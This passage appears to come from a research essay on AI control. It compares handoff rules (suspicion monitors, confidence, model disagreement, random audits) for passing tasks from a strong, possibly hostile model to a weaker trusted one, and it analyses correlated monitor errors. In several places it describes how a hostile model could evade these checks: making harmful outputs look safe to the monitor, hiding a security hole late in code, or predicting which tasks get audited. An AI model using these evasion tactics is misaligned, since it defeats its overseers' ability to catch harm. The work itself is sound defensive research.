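Dₜ measures how far the system's probabilities at position t are from the trusted model's, and Iₜ is the most that the token chosen there can change the expected score. On the safety tests, both were largest in the first few tokens, which often determine whether the model refuses. On maths and coding, Iₜ was spread more evenly over the answer.

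The proposed method, SecureSD, applies the strict check to the first few tokens and the relaxed check to the rest. On harmful requests, strictly checking only the first token raised the share of the advantage kept by 27 percentage points for the Qwen models but only 4 for the Llama models. With four strict tokens, the gain for Llama was 32 points. Speed hardly changed in either case.

Strict checking at the start of a response can also help later on. In a test where the harmful part was meant to come after the strictly checked section, SecureSD raised the share of failed attacks on the Qwen models from 41.5% to 60.5%, close to the large model's own 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a good opening makes the two models disagree more about later harmful drafts, so even the relaxed check rejects more of them.

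This is a good reason for a handoff rule to set a lower threshold at the start of an answer when the worry is a dishonest user. It is a much weaker reason when the strong model may be hostile, because the model can write a security hole on line 200 of a program after an ordinary beginning. The closest equivalent in a coding job is probably the early design decisions, such as where to store passwords, since much of the later code depends on them.

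### Handing over a token, an action or a request

With token handoffs, the weak model usually has to continue a sentence or a line of code that the strong model started. It can correct a single bad choice but can't easily change a bad design. Many token-level rules, including Nudging, also return control to the strong model almost immediately. If that model is hostile, it gets another chance to steer the text towards the same harmful result, much like the repeated attempts that Wan and colleagues analyse. Token handoffs suit problems that a few words can settle, such as whether an answer begins as a refusal.

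Handoffs between actions fit the Simplex approach best. The software can stop before an edit or command takes effect, save a copy, run tests and check whether the weak model could recover from the result. The strong model's action should go ahead only if it doesn't set off the trigger and also passes this recovery check. Deleting the old customer records, for example, might get a low suspicion score because it is a normal part of a conversion, yet remove the only way to undo the conversion.

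The operator also has to decide how long the weak model stays in charge. Suppose a job takes 20 actions and the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of them. If control returns to the strong model after each handoff, the weak model performs about 5% of the actions. If the weak model keeps control until the job ends, it performs about 39%, since 64% of jobs include at least one false alarm. Keeping the weak model in charge limits further attempts by a hostile strong model, but loses a lot of useful work. A compromise is to return control after harmless-looking alarms and wait for an audit after serious ones. A strong model that has just tried to do deliberate harm is no more trustworthy after the weak model has repaired the damage, whereas the car's main controller can safely resume once there is enough distance.

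If the trigger fires before the strong model starts, the weak model can take the whole request without inheriting any untrusted work. If it fires later, the software can get nearly the same protection by discarding the strong model's work and having the weak model start again from the original files. Suppose the weak model would complete 70% of jobs if it kept the unfinished work and 60% if it started again, and that one harm is as bad as failing 30 jobs. Starting again is then better if the strong model's work has more than a 0.1/30, or 0.33%, chance of containing a harm that the weak model would miss.

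That threshold is easy to reach once an alarm has gone off. In the 10,000-task example, about 15% of the monitor's alarms were correct. If only one in 20 of those correct alarms came with another, unnoticed harm in the earlier edits, the chance of such a harm after any given alarm would be about 0.8%. The web shop should therefore usually restart login work after a serious alarm, as long as the strong model has changed only files that the software can restore.

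## The four rules on the same tasks, alone and combined

The four rules are easiest to compare on the same tasks with the same number of interventions. In the example of 10,000 tasks, 100 of which would end in harm, the monitor sent 585 tasks to the weak model. Suppose that each of the other rules may also intervene in 585 tasks.

### What each rule catches

In the first half of the comparison, the strong model makes honest mistakes. The suspicion score catches 90 of the 100 harms, as before, and each false alarm loses 0.3 of a completed task. In the earlier example, 60 harms were among the 1,000 tasks where the strong model's confidence was lowest, so we assume that 45 are among the lowest 585. The weak model is only 10 percentage points worse on those tasks, so each false alarm loses 0.1 of a completed task. We assume that disagreement catches 50 harms, because the weak model rates the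 other 50 mistakes as plausible. Each false alarm from disagreement loses 0.4 of a completed task, because the models often disagree on hard tasks where the strong one is right.

An operator who audits 585 random tasks hands over only those in which the auditor finds harm. If auditors recognise 80% of the harm they examine, the operator hands over about five tasks, with no false alarms. At an hour each, the audits take 585 hours. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the result of handing over 585 random tasks without auditing them.

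In the second half, the model is hostile and can manipulate the part of each signal that it writes. We assume that it is confident in every harmful output, that the monitor scores its harmful outputs no higher than harmless ones, and that under the disagreement rule it commits only harms that the weak model also commits fairly often. Auditors recognise 40% of its harms instead of 80%. We also assume that it still causes only 100 harms, which favours every rule.

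| | Confidence | Suspicion score | Disagreement | Random audits | Random handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest errors: tasks solved | 8,856 | 8,762 | 8,696 | 8,910 | 8,736 |
| Honest errors: harms released | 55 | 10 | 50 | 95 | 94 |
| Honest errors: net value at H = 30 | 7,206 | 8,462 | 7,196 | 6,050 | 5,912 |
| Hostile model: tasks solved | 8,852 | 8,736 | 8,676 | 8,910 | 8,736 |
| Hostile model: harms released | 100 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
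| Hostile model: net value at H = 30 | 5,852 | 5,912 | 5,676 | 5,980 | 5,912 |
| What the strong model controls | The whole signal | The text or activations that the monitor reads | Its own probabilities, but not the weak model's | The output, but not the random draw | Nothing |
| What it must know | Nothing | What the monitor misses | What the weak model finds plausible | Which tasks the operator will audit, or what auditors overlook | Which tasks the software will draw |
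| What it must give up | Nothing | Little, if a small change does the harm | Harms that the weak model would rarely commit | Frequent harm, if it wants to stay undetected | About 6% of its harms |

Against honest mistakes, the suspicion score does much better than the other rules, but only because of the assumed 90% catch rate. If the monitor caught fewer than 49 harms, confidence would do better. Confidence and disagreement perform almost equally well, and a few harms more or less would reverse their order.

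Against the hostile model, every rule ends up close to the 5,940 that the weak model achieves alone. Audits do slightly better, but a gain of 40 tasks wouldn't justify 585 hours of checking. If the hostile model caused more than 100 harms, using only the weak model would clearly be best.

The figure for disagreement is probably too low because it counts every harm in full. If the mistakes that a weak model might also make do half the usual damage, the net value is 7,176, nearly the same as with honest errors.

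### The floor from random checks

Random handoffs stop about six of the 100 harms in both halves of the table. Each task has a 5.85% chance of going to the weak model, and nothing the strong model writes can change that, provided it can't interfere with the software that makes the draw.

Handing off by score guarantees no such minimum. If harmful outputs score no higher than harmless ones, the 585 handoffs stop about six harms, the same as 585 random handoffs would. If the strong model can make its harmful outputs look safer than ordinary work, the handoffs stop fewer than six, and possibly none.

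Random handoffs provide this floor, but they lose about 30 completed tasks for every harm they stop, while the score loses fewer than two when errors are honest. To stop half of the harms with random handoffs, the operator would have to hand over half of the tasks and lose about 1,485 completed ones.

The table doesn't show what auditors learn about the strong model. Even if auditors recognise only 40% of the harms they audit, 585 random audits have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 100 harms. A random handoff without a check may prevent a harm, but nobody learns that the strong model would have caused it.

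### Either trigger, or both

An operator with two triggers can hand over when either fires or only when both do. Let m₁ and m₂ be their miss rates and f₁ and f₂ their false alarm rates. If their errors are independent:

either fires: miss rate = m₁m₂, false alarm rate = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

both fire: miss rate = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, false alarm rate = f₁f₂

Medical researchers use the same rules to combine diagnostic tests, and they often assume independence. One reason, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, is that manufacturers typically don't report how the results of different tests depend on each other. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both triggers miss the same harm is:

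m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The chance that both raise the same false alarm has the same form, with f in place of m.

Suppose the web shop adds a second monitor that, like the first, misses 10% of harms and wrongly flags 5% of harmless tasks. The table compares the case where the two monitors' errors are independent with the case where they have a correlation of 0.4.

| | Harms released | False alarms | Tasks solved | Net value at H = 30 |
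|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10 | 495 | 8,762 | 8,462 |
| Either fires, independent | 1 | 965 | 8,620 | 8,590 |
| Either fires, correlation 0.4 | 4.6 | 777 | 8,677 | 8,539 |
| Both fire, independent | 19 | 25 | 8,903 | 8,333 |
| Both fire, correlation 0.4 | 15.4 | 213 | 8,846 | 8,384 |

Correlation between the monitors makes each rule worse at its purpose. Handing over when either monitor fires lets 4.6 harms through instead of one, and handing over only when both fire leaves 213 false alarms instead of 25. The net benefit of the second monitor falls from 129 tasks to 77. Part of that benefit comes from making more handoffs, so the operator should compare it with what the first monitor would achieve alone at a lower threshold.

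If two monitors are equally accurate, the correlation between them changes how much the rules differ but not which rule is better. Requiring both to fire before handing over is better than using a single monitor only if H is below about 16, and handing over when either fires is better only if H is above that.

If an audit serves as the second trigger, a handoff happens only when the monitor flags a task and an auditor then finds harm in it. This removes all 495 false alarms. But auditors who recognise 80% of harm would miss 18 of the 90 flagged harms, and the net value would fall from 8,462 to 8,070. At H = 30, the shop therefore does better by handing over every flagged task immediately than by having a person confirm each alarm.

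Repeating a similar test may add nothing except false alarms. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues calculated in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024) that two tests that each find 90% of cases would together find 99% if they were independent, but 94.5% if their correlation were 0.5. In their data on patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice, the first test found nine of ten cancers. The second missed the same one and wrongly flagged another 48 of 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to measure the benefit of a second test precisely, but the increase in false alarms is clear.

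The operator could also use part of the budget for random checks. Suppose the shop hands over the 485 highest-scoring tasks and audits 100 random tasks from the rest, and that the 485 include 88 of the 90 harms the monitor caught before. When errors are honest, this change loses the equivalent of about 30 completed tasks. If a hostile model hides all 100 harms from the monitor, the audits prevent only about one of them but have a 57% chance of finding at least one, or 34% if auditors recognise only 40% of harm. Over three such batches, the 57% chance rises to 92%.

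### How often programs and models make the same mistakes

Random selection is the only trigger here whose independence the operator can guarantee by design. For all the others, the operator has to measure how much the errors overlap. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring this for a handoff rule. Yang ran several checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, including 560 that a check should block.

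Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A filter that looked for fixed text patterns missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, very close to what independence predicts. Adding a crude check of a different kind can therefore help more than adding a second good judge.

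The filter was weak on actions that its patterns did not target, missing 53% of a set of them in areas such as cloud accounts and databases. Adding patterns for cloud systems cut its overall misses by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any panel of three judges had let through. An operator who judges each check by its own accuracy would have counted the new patterns as an improvement, even though they had no effect on the whole system.

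None of Yang's test cases came from an adversary that adapted to the checks, and Yang warns against relying on the result when facing one. If a hostile model can reliably find outputs that both checks miss, it can get all its harmful outputs past them, even if the checks rarely miss the same accidental harm.

Engineers ran into shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million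 more.

The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed on the same test twice. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

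Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they caution that they studied only one small program and that their result means redundancy may help less than the theory predicts, not that it never helps.

Both halves of that conclusion also hold for programs written by AI agents. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 such programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program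 in a group made, but not those that most of the group shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When one model had written all five, that share was only 24%. Using different prompts or programming languages made much less difference than using different models. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program has to accept, where security holes often are.

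Shared errors matter most for a disagreement trigger, which can't fire when both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. A better weak model makes fewer mistakes, but those it still makes may be more likely to match the strong model's.

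Adding monitors quickly stops helping. If k monitors have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was no better than its best member.

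A panel can still outperform each of its members, as it did in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a model from another family adds more than a new prompt for the same model. Both studies measured ordinary judging errors, and Kohli used questions on which people often disagree, so missed harms could be more or less correlated.

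This weakens a common argument for layering safeguards. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time and were independent, they would all fail only once in ten billion cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) accepts that layering is better than relying on one technique, but the benefit depends on the layers not failing together.

### Which rule for which case

For honest errors, the suspicion score is the best rule to start with, and confidence is the best one to add. Under the assumptions above, handing over when either rule triggers would stop 4.5 more harms than the score alone, worth 135 completed tasks, and lose 51 tasks to extra false alarms. These figures assume that the two rules' errors are independent, and at a correlation of 0.2 the benefit would almost disappear. Adding disagreement instead of confidence would stop five more harms than the score alone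 but lose 203 tasks, so it would be worthwhile only if H were above about 41.

Guarding against misuse requires a suspicion score based on both the request and the answer, and a weak model that lacks the dangerous ability. Disagreement between the two models is a better second trigger than low confidence, because the strong model can have high confidence in an answer that helps a criminal. An answer that avoids both triggers must get a low suspicion score and be something the weak model might have written, so it gives a user little that they couldn't have gotten from the weak model directly. Random audits can add some deterrence.

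An operator worried that the strong model will do many small harms should reserve part of the budget for random audits, even though the audits prevent almost no harm directly. The auditors should also differ from the monitor, because although random selection doesn't depend on the monitor's mistakes, an auditor built on a similar language model may overlook the same harm. A person who runs the finished login code is less likely to miss what the monitor missed.

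None of these rates is reassuring when a single harm would be irreversible. A random check of 5.85% of tasks would miss that harm at least 94% of the time, and nobody can test a combination of triggers thoroughly enough to rely on it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. To be 95% confident that two triggers together miss at most one harmful output in 10,000, the web shop would need to test about 30,000 harmful outputs and find none that both triggers missed. If the strong model is hostile, those outputs would also have to resemble ones it has not yet produced.

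The operator can instead assign certain types of action to the weak model, without waiting for a signal. Giving it all 50 irreversible actions from the earlier audit example loses only about 15 completed tasks. The weak model can still make a serious mistake, so an auditor should check its actions before they take effect. Consensus sampling is an alternative for simple decisions about whether to run a command.
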